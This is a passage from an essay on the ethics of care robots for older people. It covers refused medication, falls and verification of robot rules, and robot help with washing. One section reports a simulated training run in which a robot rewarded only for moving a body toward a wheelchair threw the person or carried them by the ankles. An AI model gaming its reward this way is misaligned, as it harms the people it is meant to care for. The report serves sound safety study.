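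Autonomy normally takes priority when these values conflict, even over safety. The ethicists argue that older adults should have the same freedom to take risks as younger ones, unless they are cognitively impaired. Someone who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame may go without it, and should be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use it. They make an exception for threats to life. If a user tells the robot to drop him from a balcony, it should refuse, partly because it can't determine whether he has made a competent decision.

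The framework suggests that when a resident misses her tablets, a sensor should alert her rather than a distant carer, so that she can decide whether to take them. The robot should not normally report on her to outsiders without her permission. How strongly it may urge her to take the tablets depends on what she agreed to when it arrived. A physiotherapist may coax a reluctant patient, but a robot that did so without prior agreement would be working against the person it was meant to serve.

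The project asked panels of older people in Britain, France and the Netherlands what they wanted from such a robot. Their main concerns were mobility, looking after themselves and isolation. The research also found that older people wanted to control who learned of their growing frailty, and that users of remote care systems had complained of losing this control. This supports the framework's caution about reporting, since a missed dose can be a sign of frailty. The evidence is indirect, because a general wish for control doesn't show how someone would feel about a call to a nurse over missed heart tablets.

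The ethicists were more permissive about persuasion. Care-O-bot could show a simple face on its tablet that looked worried about the user, or displeased when she was impatient. They thought a feature's benefits might justify it even if users didn't much like it, provided that the designers had consulted older people and listened to them. That reasoning may be sound when the face helps users practise social skills. But if a lonely resident refused a pill, a worried face would press her to swallow it to comfort a machine that feels no worry.

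### The same refusals under each approach

The first case is a competent resident who refuses insulin because she is tired of injections, and who knows what may follow. Under Townsend and colleagues' rules, the robot gives it anyway. Under the Andersons' principle, the robot accepts her refusal, as long as somebody has recorded it as fully autonomous. The ACCOMPANY framework also favours accepting it, although its exception for threats to life makes the answer less certain if she may die. The balcony example doesn't justify overriding her because, unlike declining to drop someone, injecting her against her will does something to her body.

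In a care home, the robot should still tell the nurse. The ACCOMPANY default against reporting suits a private home, where a call alerts someone who would not otherwise have known. A nurse who gave out the insulin herself would see the refusal anyway, so telling her reveals much less than telling the resident's family. The robot should tell the resident that it is reporting the refusal, because she may want to explain her reasons before anyone hears the robot's account.

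Suppose a resident with dementia refuses a blood-pressure tablet that she took willingly yesterday. Her assent yesterday doesn't cover today's dose, and her diagnosis doesn't show that she lacks capacity for this decision. The 2025 rules would apply to her exactly as they did to the first resident, because they depend only on the medicine. The Andersons' principle would probably favour another attempt, since her refusal may not be fully autonomous and missing the tablet could do some harm. The ACCOMPANY framework is little help, because it assumes users with nearly intact cognition.

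If a resident refuses a tablet she accepted yesterday, the robot can reasonably offer it again, but her earlier agreement may not show what she wants now. She may have agreed because she wanted the tablet, or because she usually goes along with whoever is holding the cup. Today she may feel sick or have trouble swallowing, or the tablet may have made her dizzy. If the robot reminds her that she agreed before, she is likely to feel accused of something she can't remember. The robot would do better to wait half an hour, ask once more in the same words, and tell the nurse what she said and did.

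Repeated asking is riskier with this resident than with the first. She may forget each refusal, so a fifth request would seem new to her, and a robot that doesn't get tired or embarrassed could keep asking until she said yes. That "yes" would be weak evidence of what she wants, because the robot would have ignored her four earlier refusals. The care professionals whom Kim and colleagues surveyed leaned towards stopping after about three attempts, but even three may be too many within ten minutes.

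A robot could avoid the argument by hiding the tablet in her yoghurt. The 2025 rules require the robot to give a critical medicine but don't limit how, so this would comply. The Andersons' program can only accept the refusal or try again. If a designer added hiding the medicine as another action, it would presumably need a score of −2 for autonomy, which is on the Andersons' scale but unused, and the program would have no judged case to learn from. The ACCOMPANY framework rules out hiding medicine from a competent user, because she would lose the choice without knowing she had one.

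Good practice in English care homes is to hide medicine only from a resident who lacks the capacity to decide about it, and only after a best-interests decision that involves the prescriber and a pharmacist. The pharmacist is needed because crushing some tablets changes how they work. A robot that delivers food containing hidden medicine can become part of the deception, for example if the resident asks it what is in her yoghurt. She may also give the bowl to her roommate. Staff should therefore bring the meal themselves and stay until she has finished it.

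### What to leave to staff

A robot can remind a resident, say what a medicine is for, accept a refusal and tell a nurse. Staff should keep the following decisions:

- whether she has the capacity to refuse this medicine now
- whether this dose is critical today, given what she has eaten and how she is
- whether to persuade her, beyond one plain explanation and one later request
- whether to give any medicine after a refusal, openly or hidden
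- whether to tell her family

The robot should still use the ladder's measure of urgency, but to decide how quickly to call someone. The preliminary rule could be that when a resident refuses a medicine, the robot doesn't give it, tells her that it will inform the nurse, and leaves a note for the next medicine round. If the medicine is critical, a defeater would apply and the robot would call the nurse at once, or early enough for her to arrive before harm is likely. EthEl's estimate of hours could be a better guide to when to call than a standard two-hour limit.

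This rule is hardest to follow on night shifts, because the only nurse may be busy on another floor. The robot should then call the next person on a list that staff have drawn up, and keep calling until somebody answers. It still shouldn't give the insulin. If no one can come, the home has too few staff on duty to look after a resident who needs insulin, and letting the robot override her refusal would only hide the shortage.

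## A resident has fallen and does not want help called

A resident who refuses a tablet can usually reconsider at the next medicine round, but one who has fallen and refuses help may have much less time and may lose the ability to answer. Calinescu and colleagues use this situation to explain how engineers check a robot's rules before anyone depends on them. Their original rule would have left an unconscious person on the floor. The repaired rule gets that person help, but it gives very little weight to a conscious person's refusal.

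### The ALMI robot and its rules

Their example is ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), a prototype that adds perception, speech and planning software to TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. Its intended user lives at home and has mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project developed two uses with potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona, a major Spanish care provider. In one, the robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by bringing the ingredients and reminding her of the steps. In the other, it calls emergency support if she is lying on the floor or there is a fire.

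The published tests mostly cover moving around and helping with meals. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (2022), an early paper from the project, used a simulated case study. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, describes later tests in a home-like setting, where a real TIAGo moved between rooms, retrieved objects and changed its route to avoid a person. He reports no test of its response to a fall, although the project's video includes a simulated fall. When the robot can't find a safe route, it may wait until the way is clear or ask the person to move. This works when the person in the way is cooking, but not when a resident has fallen across a hallway and can't move aside.

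Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules:

- At mealtimes, the robot tells the user within ten minutes that it is time to eat. If she is busy with something it shouldn't interrupt, it reminds her later.
- When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- When the robot detects a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes. If she doesn't assent, it must not call for four minutes.

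The ban on calling lasts four minutes in the paper's table of rules but three minutes in its text. The faults described below occur with either number. The paper gives no medical reason for any of these limits, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* allows five minutes for the smoke-alarm call, so the limits are probably placeholders.

### Four kinds of fault

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of well-formedness issue, or fault in a set of rules: conflict, redundancy, insufficiency and over-restriction.

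Rules conflict when a robot cannot obey them all. Some rules conflict every time they apply, such as one that requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another that forbids it to open them for 40. Others conflict only in particular situations, so the conflict is harder to spot. Suppose ALMI's user falls at noon and refuses help. The robot must not call anyone until 12:04, or 12:03 by the paper's other figure. Thirty seconds after the fall, a smoke alarm sounds, and the robot must call by 12:02:30, but her refusal of help with the fall still forbids the call.

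A rule is redundant if removing it wouldn't change what the robot is allowed to do. If one rule requires a call within four minutes of a fall and another requires the same call within ten, the second is redundant. Redundancy does no immediate harm, but someone may later change one rule and forget the other.

The curtain rule is insufficient because a robot can obey it and still leave the curtains open while a resident undresses. A set of rules is over-restrictive if obeying it prevents the robot from doing something it ought to do. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. So it has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, even if its designers want it to stay with her for at least half an hour.

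ALMI's third rule is also too restrictive in a more dangerous way. It prevents the robot from calling for help if the resident "does not assent", and an unconscious resident cannot assent. The rule therefore treats her as if she had refused help, although a neighbour who found her would not take her silence for a refusal.

### The repaired rule

Calinescu and colleagues shorten the rule's ban to one minute, so that it ends before the robot has to respond to a later smoke alarm. They also apply the ban only if the user is responsive.

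| User's condition | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Responds and assents | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but doesn't assent | don't call for 4 minutes | don't call for 1 minute |
| Doesn't respond | don't call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

The repair requires the robot to tell whether the user is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep-learning software to check for a response. If the robot misses a quiet answer, it may call help for someone who has refused it, which is unwelcome but probably safe. If it mistakes a voice on the television for the resident's, it may fail to call help while she lies unconscious. Designers should therefore require strong evidence before the robot counts her as responsive.

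The repaired rule still treats a missing "yes" as a "no". A user who is confused after hitting her head might answer, "Is that you, Mum?" She has responded but hasn't assented, so the rule forbids the call. A simpler repair would forbid the call only if she refuses it. Silence and confusion would then both lead to a call, because neither is a refusal. The robot would need to recognise a refusal, but it already has to recognise assent.

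Shortening the ban is also an odd way to deal with a fire. The smoke and fall rules conflict because both use the same action, "call emergency support". A user who doesn't want an ambulance for her hip has not refused the fire brigade. If the designers gave the robot separate actions for fires and falls, her refusal could block only the call about her fall. They could then decide how long her refusal should last by considering only falls.

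Calinescu and colleagues' description of the robot's software lets the smoke alarm override the ban, which would also resolve the conflict without shortening the ban. However, it otherwise allows a call after a fall only if the user assents. Read literally, it omits the exception for an unresponsive person, so an engineer working from it could reintroduce the fault that the repair had removed.

### How software finds the faults

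Engineers can check the rules in pairs or as a whole set. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the pairwise method. In this method, software turns each rule into a small process that waits for its trigger and then allows only what the rule permits. An event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A program called a model checker runs two processes side by side and searches for a point where nothing can happen except perhaps the passing of time. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, a toolkit that supports this work.

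One example in the 2025 paper is a firefighting drone. If its battery is critically low and the air is cooler than 25°C, it must fly home within a minute. After sounding its alarm, it must not fly home for five minutes. The model checker found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, the rules deadlock 47 seconds later.

ALMI's repaired rules appear to have the same problem, although Calinescu and colleagues do not mention it. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at noon, and the user hurries towards the kitchen and falls at 12:01:15. The robot has until 12:02 to call and has not yet done so. She refuses help, so it must not call until 12:02:15, and it cannot obey both rules. The one-minute ban prevents the conflict when the fall comes first, but not always when the alarm comes first. Separate calls for fires and falls would prevent it in either order.

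Feng and colleagues check all the rules together. Their tool translates the rules into logic and uses a program called LEGOS to check whether any sequence of events fits a given combination of statements. To test for over-restriction, someone writes down what the robot must be able to do, such as calling for help for an unresponsive person. If no sequence includes that action and obeys every rule, the program produces a proof, and the tool highlights the parts of the rules that cause the conflict. To test for insufficiency, someone writes down what must not happen, and the program looks for a sequence in which it happens even though the robot obeys every rule.

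This method covers interactions among three or more rules, which a pairwise check can miss. Feng and colleagues accept that it doesn't detect every situational conflict. The software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone, but it can report that an unconscious user gets no help only if somebody has stated that the robot should help her.

### Faults in 233 rules

*LEGOS-SLEEC* describes an experiment in which eight experts wrote 233 rules and found 40 well-formedness issues. Two were engineers, one was a doctor, and the others worked in law, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis. Feng and colleagues published a fuller account of the rules, which cover nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot and a drone that looks for tree disease. They list a third engineer instead of the doctor. They report 62 issues in their summary, but the genuine issues in their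 results table add up to 68: 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 over-restrictions. Neither paper explains the differences.

All these counts support the conclusion that careful people leave faults in their rules. The experts had met to review the rules by hand before the software checked them. The software took less than a minute for each system, and the experts thought that using it earlier would have saved them at least ten hours. However, the experts also co-wrote the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the people who developed the method. None of them took part as an older person or a care worker, so the study can't show what those groups would have added.

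Every system had at least one insufficiency, and these took the most discussion. For example, the software could find a sequence in which a patient disconnected a sensor that monitored her health, but the experts had to decide whether she was entitled to do so or the system was at fault for allowing it. They dismissed six such reports as spurious. To fix the genuine faults, they mostly added rules (60% of changes) and seldom removed any (10%).

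The tool found three situational conflicts and one genuine insufficiency in ALMI's 39 rules, but no over-restriction. So either the over-restriction in the 2026 paper is in a different version of the rules, or nobody had set the tool to check for it. Feng and colleagues list ALMI as "deployed", but Calinescu and colleagues call it a prototype, which fits the published tests better.

A later version of the tool shows less irrelevant information. For a conflict in ALMI's rules, the old version displayed 15 sensor values, of which users needed three, and the new one displayed only those three. Four practitioners tried both versions, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* reports that each worked faster with the new one. But each person used the two versions on different cases, and the doctor, using the old version, was faster on the ALMI conflict than either person who used the new one. The trial is too small to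 show how much time the change saves.

### A robot that finishes fetching the food

Even faultless rules help only if the robot follows them. To check that it does, engineers build a model of its control software and search the model for any sequence of events that breaks a rule.

Calinescu and colleagues imagine a design team that has the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The model checker produces a counterexample. The robot has told the user it is mealtime and gone to fetch ingredients when it detects her on the floor. It carries on for three minutes before abandoning the task. Two minutes later, she assents and it calls for help. That is five minutes after it detected her, one more than the original rule allows.

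In this hypothetical model, the user wanted help and got it late because of a decision about priorities that may have seemed harmless when the team was thinking about making pasta. The method is meant to find such errors on paper.

Verification cannot show how long a fall might go unnoticed, which a care provider needs to know, because the four minutes begin when the robot detects her. If she falls in the bedroom while the robot is in the kitchen, she could lie there for an hour without the robot breaking the rule. Verification also cannot show that the real microphone will pick up her answer.

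### After the first minute

Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to accommodate the smoke alarm. They don't argue that a person's refusal should count for only one minute. Elsewhere, they observe that consent may need renewing only over days or weeks. A resident's refusal after a fall needs checking sooner, because her condition can change within minutes, but that is a reason to keep asking how she is rather than to let her refusal expire.

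The repaired rule doesn't cover what happens after its ban on calling runs out. In the rule language Getir Yaman and colleagues define, the rule then ends and waits for its next trigger, so the robot may call in the second minute or not at all. If it calls, it has delayed the call briefly but has not respected the resident's refusal. If it doesn't call, she may be in danger. Suppose she says no and loses consciousness three minutes later. The robot checked her responsiveness when it found her, while she was still talking. Unless it detects her on the floor again as a new event, none of the three rules requires it to call. The repaired rules therefore don't adequately protect an unconscious person, as the repair should have done.

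Another problem is that the ban starts when the robot detects her, not when she answers. In the counterexample, the robot gets her answer after five minutes. If she had said no then, the ban under the repaired rule would have ended four minutes earlier, so her refusal would have prevented nothing.

One minute makes more sense as the interval between checks. The robot could ask every minute whether she is still all right. Each clear answer would extend her refusal by another minute, and if she stopped answering, the robot would call for help. Asking this is also fairer than asking again for permission to call, because the robot would be checking on her without trying to wear her down. But renewing the ban on calling each time would bring back the conflict with the smoke alarm, which is another reason to separate the two calls.

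The resident may have good reasons to refuse help. The robot is triggered by a person on the floor, so she may only have knelt down to look for an earring. She may be bruised and embarrassed, or afraid that another ambulance call will lead to another conversation about whether she can go on living alone. A competent adult is entitled to act on such reasons. But a blow to the head can cause confusion, and ALMI's intended user already has some cognitive impairment. The robot can't assess whether she has the capacity to refuse, so if her answers stop making sense, it should let a person speak to her.

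A resident is also more likely to refuse help if her only choices are emergency support and nobody. The robot could ask whether she can get up, and whether she would like it to ring her son or a neighbour. If she can't get up, waiting becomes riskier, because lying on a hard floor for hours can damage skin and muscle. It is best to settle this before any fall. She might agree that the robot will ring her son if she is still on the floor after half an hour, whatever she says then. The robot would be following her own instruction, and it should remind her of the agreement before it calls.

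### With staff down the corridor

In a care home, the robot should tell staff at once that a resident is on the floor, even if she asks it not to. As with refused insulin, telling staff reveals little, because they would probably find her on their next round anyway. Because telling staff is not treatment, she can still refuse to let them examine her, lift her or call an ambulance, and she can discuss that refusal with someone able to judge her condition and capacity.

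The robot should tell the resident that it is calling staff, and pass on what she said. It could say, "Mrs Evans is on the floor. She is talking, and she doesn't want help." That gives a care worker a reason to knock and ask before reaching for the hoist. Without that message, staff may treat her as if she had never refused.

If the robot calls staff, they will record the fall, and her family may hear of it. The next day she may find a sensor mat beside her bed, or somebody may tell her not to walk to the bathroom alone. These are losses of privacy and independence, and staff should discuss such measures with her instead of treating them as automatic. But she can resist them later, which she may not be able to do if she has an injury that nobody has seen. A resident who often sits on the floor by choice, to stretch or to pray, should be able to agree an exception with staff.

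A shared room makes the robot's check less reliable. If it asks "Are you okay?" and the roommate answers, it may mistake her reply for one from the woman on the floor. This matters less if the robot calls staff in every case, because the call then doesn't depend on the answer. The conflict with the smoke alarm should also be rare, since the building's fire system should alert staff without the robot.

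A rule that requires the robot to call within four minutes doesn't limit how long staff take to come. At night, the robot may have to work down a list of staff, as it would after a resident refuses medicine. The rule language has an "otherwise" clause for missed deadlines, which a home could use to alert the next person if nobody acknowledges the call within, say, two minutes.

While she waits, the robot can stay and keep talking to her if she wants company. If she fell on the way back from the toilet, she may be half undressed, so once a care worker has answered, the robot should turn its camera away but keep listening in case she stops responding.

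## Help with washing and using the toilet

When a resident refuses medicine or falls, a robot can avoid the hardest decisions by fetching a person. But when she needs help with washing or using the toilet, a person's presence may be what troubles her. She has done these things alone since childhood, and now somebody has to see and touch parts of her body that she keeps covered. A robot might spare her that embarrassment, or it might make her feel like an item on a production line. Philosophers have argued for both views, and surveys give each some support.

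### The argument from social dignity

In *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) argue directly for using the robot. They set aside the dignity that every human being has regardless of treatment, often called *Menschenwürde*, because neither a carer nor a robot can take it away. They focus on "social dignity", which changes with how other people treat someone. They divide it into dignity-of-self, which is roughly self-respect, and dignity-in-relation, which is the respect people show one another through their behaviour.

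Their argument has four steps:

1. People learn to use the toilet, wash and dress in private, and privacy in these activities protects their dignity-of-self.
2. A human helper takes that privacy away, so the help can injure the dignity-of-self of someone who used to manage without it.
3. A robot is a tool, so using one is closer to doing the task alone.
4. These activities were never social, so a robot that takes them over removes no valuable human contact and leaves dignity-in-relation intact.

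They conclude that robot help with these tasks is acceptable and often preferable. They would leave meals, hair care and medical examinations mostly to people, because company is part of the value of these activities. They also expect carers to benefit, since reducing intimate contact might reduce sexual harassment by the people they look after.

The third step depends on the machine's shape. Felber and colleagues cite research finding that people feel more observed the more human a machine looks, so they recommend a robot that doesn't look like a person. They accept that residents may feel unobserved even though a robot with cameras may see and transmit more than a carer would.

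The fourth step is the weakest. A resident who eats and moves about without help may be alone with a carer only when she is washing. She may mention a bad night then, or the carer may notice a sore on her heel. Felber and colleagues concede that such a resident could become more isolated. They hope that carers will use the time saved to keep residents company, but a manager could instead employ fewer carers.

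### Care without recognition

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, two early critics of care robots, argue that almost every task in caring for older people involves social and emotional needs that robots can't meet. Robert Sparrow later stated the objection in terms of recognition, which means being acknowledged as a person by someone who understands what a person is. A machine may dry a resident's back gently, but it has no regard for her to express. On this view, care given entirely by robots would wrong her even if she were content.

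This objection is stronger for conversation than for help with the toilet. A resident who wants to be alone in the bathroom isn't seeking recognition from the person helping her, and staff may recognise her best by respecting that wish. Two carers who discuss their holidays while washing her don't give her much recognition either. But this reply works only if she has enough human contact during the rest of the day. Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that she would, and Felber and colleagues quote their suspicion that "robots will inevitably be used to replace human staff". That prediction is about budgets, so a home could answer it by committing to a number of staff hours before it buys the machine.

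Joan Tronto describes care as noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and attending to how the person responds, as Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*. Her description suggests how staff and machines might share the task of washing a resident. A machine that washes and rinses people, such as the Sanyo machine they mention, does the work. Staff would still have to notice that the resident needs a wash, take responsibility for it, and find out how it felt to her as well as check that she is clean.

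### What carers might lose

Most of this debate concerns the person receiving care, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor also considers the person giving it. She argues that people develop empathy and an understanding of mutual dependence partly by caring for others, and that robots could take away that opportunity. She also accepts that a robot might help carers who are too exhausted to care well.

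The ethicist Stephen Milford raises a similar concern about incontinence care in an interview, Reinboth's *Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen* (2026). He accepts robots that assist with such care but not robots that take it over, and he opposes leaving the "ugly part" of care to machines while people do the "nice part". He thinks people should practise both helping vulnerable others and being vulnerable themselves. Asked what entitles him to tell people what they should want, he compares the issue to seat belts and speed limits.

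The comparison with seat belts is poor because a seat belt protects its wearer from serious injury, whereas a resident who prefers a machine's help with using the toilet may lose nothing she values. She has no duty to let strangers wipe her so that they can become more compassionate. Vallor's concern better supports keeping carers involved with residents who want them and making sure new carers still learn to do this work well.

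### Being handled as an object

A robot could also injure a resident's dignity by the way it moves her. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) show how this risk can arise in training. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and keeps those that score well, to teach a Japanese humanoid called AIREC to carry things in simulation, using the same method for a ball and a model of a human being. In a comparison version that rewarded the robot only for bringing the body closer to a wheelchair, it threw the simulated person or, in one run, carried them upside down by the ankles.

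Miller and colleagues largely prevented this by rewarding the robot for keeping its arms close to the person and by choosing, partly for comfort, where it should hold the person's body. The failures happened only in simulation, but they illustrate how designers have to build into a robot's training or rules every standard that a carer already knows, such as not lifting a woman by one leg. Designers may specify how to hold her ankles but forget to make the robot respond when her nightdress has ridden up.

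Human carers can also treat people as objects, particularly when they are in a hurry. A robot should therefore be judged against the care a resident actually gets, and a slow, predictable machine might compare well with a rushed carer. The risk of feeling like an object seems greatest for a resident with dementia who doesn't understand what is holding her. Felber and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want users always to be able to start and stop the machine, but a resident who can't understand the machine probably can't use its stop button.

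### Dignity as a set of capabilities

Amanda Sharkey, who works on the ethics of robots, asks which human capabilities a robot would extend and which it would restrict, rather than whether the robot is dignified in itself. She uses the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges a life by what a person is really able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities as the minimum that respect for human dignity requires, including bodily health, bodily integrity, emotions, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment.

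An assistive robot that gets a resident to the toilet as soon as she needs it protects her health and gives her more control over her day, but it would violate her bodily integrity if it moved her against her will. A monitoring robot may make it safe for her to go to the bathroom alone, or it may report so much that she stops going. A companion robot can give her pleasure and something to talk about, but it reduces her contact with other people if her family visits less because of it.

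Felber and colleagues object that the capabilities approach gives no clear verdict. In their example, Anna buys her grandmother a talking robot and then visits less often, although they both enjoy the visits more. Felber and colleagues say that considering social dignity settles whether the grandmother has gained, because the robot helps to maintain the relationship. But this assumes that better visits make up for fewer of them, which was the question in doubt.

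The capabilities approach also draws attention to waiting, which the argument about being seen leaves out. A resident who rings for help and wets herself before anyone comes has suffered a serious indignity, although nobody was looking at her. If a machine could take her to the toilet at once, that might be a stronger argument for using it than privacy, and it would also apply to residents who don't mind a carer seeing them.

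### What nurses, patients and relatives expect

In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) asked people about PfleKoRo, a German project to develop a robot that helps nurses turn and hold bedridden people. Sixteen nurses, nine of them from a nursing home, discussed a scenario in three online focus groups. The researchers also showed four intensive-care patients and four relatives a short video of the robot, then interviewed them individually.

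One nurse feared that patients would feel they were being put through "mass processing", because people associate robot arms with car factories. Others worried about images of intimate areas, broken bones, and patients losing abilities they no longer used. One pointed out that a robot turning a patient wouldn't alert the nurse to a wound on the far side. Another expected employers to push for the use of an expensive machine once they had bought it, which would leave residents less free to choose their helper.

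At the end, the nurses named the issues they thought most important. They mentioned safety ten times and the effort of using the robot eight times, but privacy and staffing levels only once each. Six of the eight patients and relatives raised staffing, mostly fearing that the home or hospital would count the robot as a member of staff. The patients otherwise had few objections. One disliked the idea of a "soulless being" moving her, another said she wouldn't be afraid as long as a person was there too, and a third said the robot would never be in a bad mood.

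These differences are only suggestive, because the nurses had two hours and were asked several questions about possible harms, whereas the patients and relatives were asked one question in a short interview. But *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* (2023), which surveyed older people and professional carers after they had met a humanoid, also found that older people rated the robot higher than the carers did, both as a companion and as an assistant. Neither study asked people about being washed by a robot.

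### Human or robot help in intimate care

For *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (2023), Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 1,273 people in the United States to imagine living in a care home where either a human or a robot was responsible for them. Each participant rated, from 0 to 6, their comfort with being helped with personal hygiene and with being brought a glass of water. For hygiene, the average was 3.93 with a human and 3.37 with a robot. For the water, it was 4.84 with a human and 4.06 with a robot.

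People therefore preferred a human even for intimate care, which counts against a general version of the social-dignity argument. But the gap between human and robot was smaller for hygiene (0.56) than for the water (0.78), although the researchers had expected it to be larger. Participants seem to have found intimate help uncomfortable from anyone, and this seems to have reduced the human helper's appeal more than the robot's.

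Among the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care, comfort didn't differ significantly between a human and a robot helper, which matters because they knew more about the situation than the others did. But in a model that let the effect of having a robot vary with age and gender, the gap in favour of a human grew by 0.37 points for roughly every 18 years of age, and needing care no longer significantly affected that gap for hygiene. By the model's estimates, an 84-year-old man who needs care would be about 0.9 points less comfortable with a robot. He would be much older than the average participant, who was 47, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that care-home residents are indifferent.

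A survey in Hong Kong found that dependence had a much larger effect. In *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) asked 385 people aged 65 to 99 to imagine a robot that worked as well as a human. Participants rated their preference for each task from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot), with 3 meaning no preference.

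| Task | Independent | Partly dependent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Getting dressed | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Brushing teeth | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.08 |
| Eating | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |

Independent people clearly wanted a human to bathe them, while dependent people leaned towards a robot. All three groups preferred human help with eating. This is close to Felber and colleagues' distinction between private and social activities, and it suggests that dependent people don't accept robots for everything.

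The survey can't show that anyone changes their mind when they become dependent, because each group contained different people. Lee and colleagues recruited in public places and excluded anyone diagnosed with cognitive impairment, so they missed many people who resemble care-home residents. Their list of 48 tasks also didn't include using the toilet. A real machine may also disappoint people. Schönmann and colleagues mention an experiment in which older people tried a robotic bathtub with human assistance. The participants didn't reject it outright, but they didn't find it useful.

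Together, the two studies give homes a good reason to ask the residents who need the help, because a panel of healthy pensioners or a resident's daughter could easily give the wrong answer in good faith.

### How far the machines have come

AIREC ("AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care") is a 150 kg prototype. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) describes a laboratory demonstration in which it put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side. Carers use this movement when they change a diaper, but the robot didn't change one. Magyar Hírlap's *Az AI által fejlesztett robotok kulcsfontosságúak lehetnek* (2025) adds that it can help people sit up and put on socks. JST's *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime* (2023) describes its use in a nursing facility as supporting exercises and making conversation.

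In November 2026, Miller and colleagues reported that the humanoid robot AIREC had moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help during the transfer. They believe no humanoid had done this before. Earlier Japanese robots had lifted real people, but a carer had helped, for example by raising the legs. The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed only 15 kg. AIREC replayed movements learned in simulation without adjusting them as it went, and some attempts failed. To hold a 50 kg person, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of turning force, but AIREC's are rated at 220.

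The training also raises a problem about refusal. To prepare the robot for spasms and tremors, the researchers applied random pushes to the simulated person's chest. The robot learned to hold the body closer and wrap a hand over the shoulder. This is sensible if the movement is a spasm. But a resident who wants to be put down may push in much the same way, and a robot trained like this could respond by holding her closer.

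Robots that wash people are at an earlier stage. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied adults aged 22 to 31 with wet wipes. They then had a soft robotic hand repeat some of the movements on a mannequin. The hand often lost contact or pressed too hard until the researchers made it adjust to the recorded pressures. Because of ethics board restrictions, they had no recordings of the chest or pelvis, so the robot has no examples for the most private parts of a wash.

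Some machines may already be in care homes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that a Shenzhen company has launched humanoid robots to help people use the toilet, bathe and dress, and that care homes in several places are piloting similar products. It says these products reduce lifting, pressure sores and falls, but it gives no figures, and the claims read like a manufacturer's.

A headline from 凤凰网 says AIREC will be changing diapers by 2030, but Magyar Hírlap reports that Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, does not expect care facilities to be using it by around 2030. Waseda University, where he works, lists body cleaning among its aims for 2050. A simpler machine, such as the shower capsule shown in Seoul, may be ready sooner. It might also fit the social-dignity argument better, because nobody would mistake it for a person.

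### What the rules should say

A preliminary rule could be that the robot helps a resident wash or use the toilet only if she has chosen it for that task. Staff should ask about each task separately, since a resident may want the robot's help in the shower but a person's help with dressing. The choice also has to be real. If the robot comes at once and a carer takes forty minutes, a resident who urgently needs the toilet will accept the robot because she can't wait, and the home may wrongly conclude that she likes it. Staff should record how long she would have had to wait for a person.

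For a resident who can't make this choice, staff would need to decide in her best interests, starting from what she used to prefer. They could introduce the robot with a familiar carer beside her and begin with a minor task such as washing her hands. If she shows fear or pulls away, they should treat that as dissent and return to human help.

A resident must also be able to change her mind while the robot is helping her. The robot should treat a word, a push or a turned head as a reason to stop, and it shouldn't ask her to confirm, because each extra question prolongs contact that she has refused. If it is holding her in the air, however, it should lower her to the nearest safe surface before letting go. After stopping, it should cover her and offer to call a carer, since she may be wet, cold and unable to finish the wash herself. If she stops a wash one day, the robot should still keep to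 her arrangement for the next.

A robot needs a separate rule for covering a resident's body, because training it only to clean would not teach it to do this. It should close the door and curtains before undressing her, uncover only the part it is washing, and cover that part again before moving on. If somebody knocks, it should cover her before anyone opens the door. In an emergency, such as when she has stopped breathing, helping her should come before covering her.

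The last rule concerns who else is present, including anyone watching remotely. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues, 2024) describes a nursing robot that acts partly on its own and partly under a remote operator's control. The robot demonstrated a patient transfer at a Tokyo exhibition in 2023. A resident who chose a robot so that no stranger would see her has not agreed to let a stranger watch her through its cameras. If the robot needs remote help, it should cover her first, tell her who would be watching, and let her ask for a carer from the home instead.

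Some residents will want a person in the room, like the German patient who felt safe as long as somebody else was there. Others will want no one else there, even though a machine strong enough to lift them could also hurt them. A carer could then wait outside the bathroom door, close enough to hear a shout. The carer would need a way to stop the machine from there, because reaching the resident might take too long.

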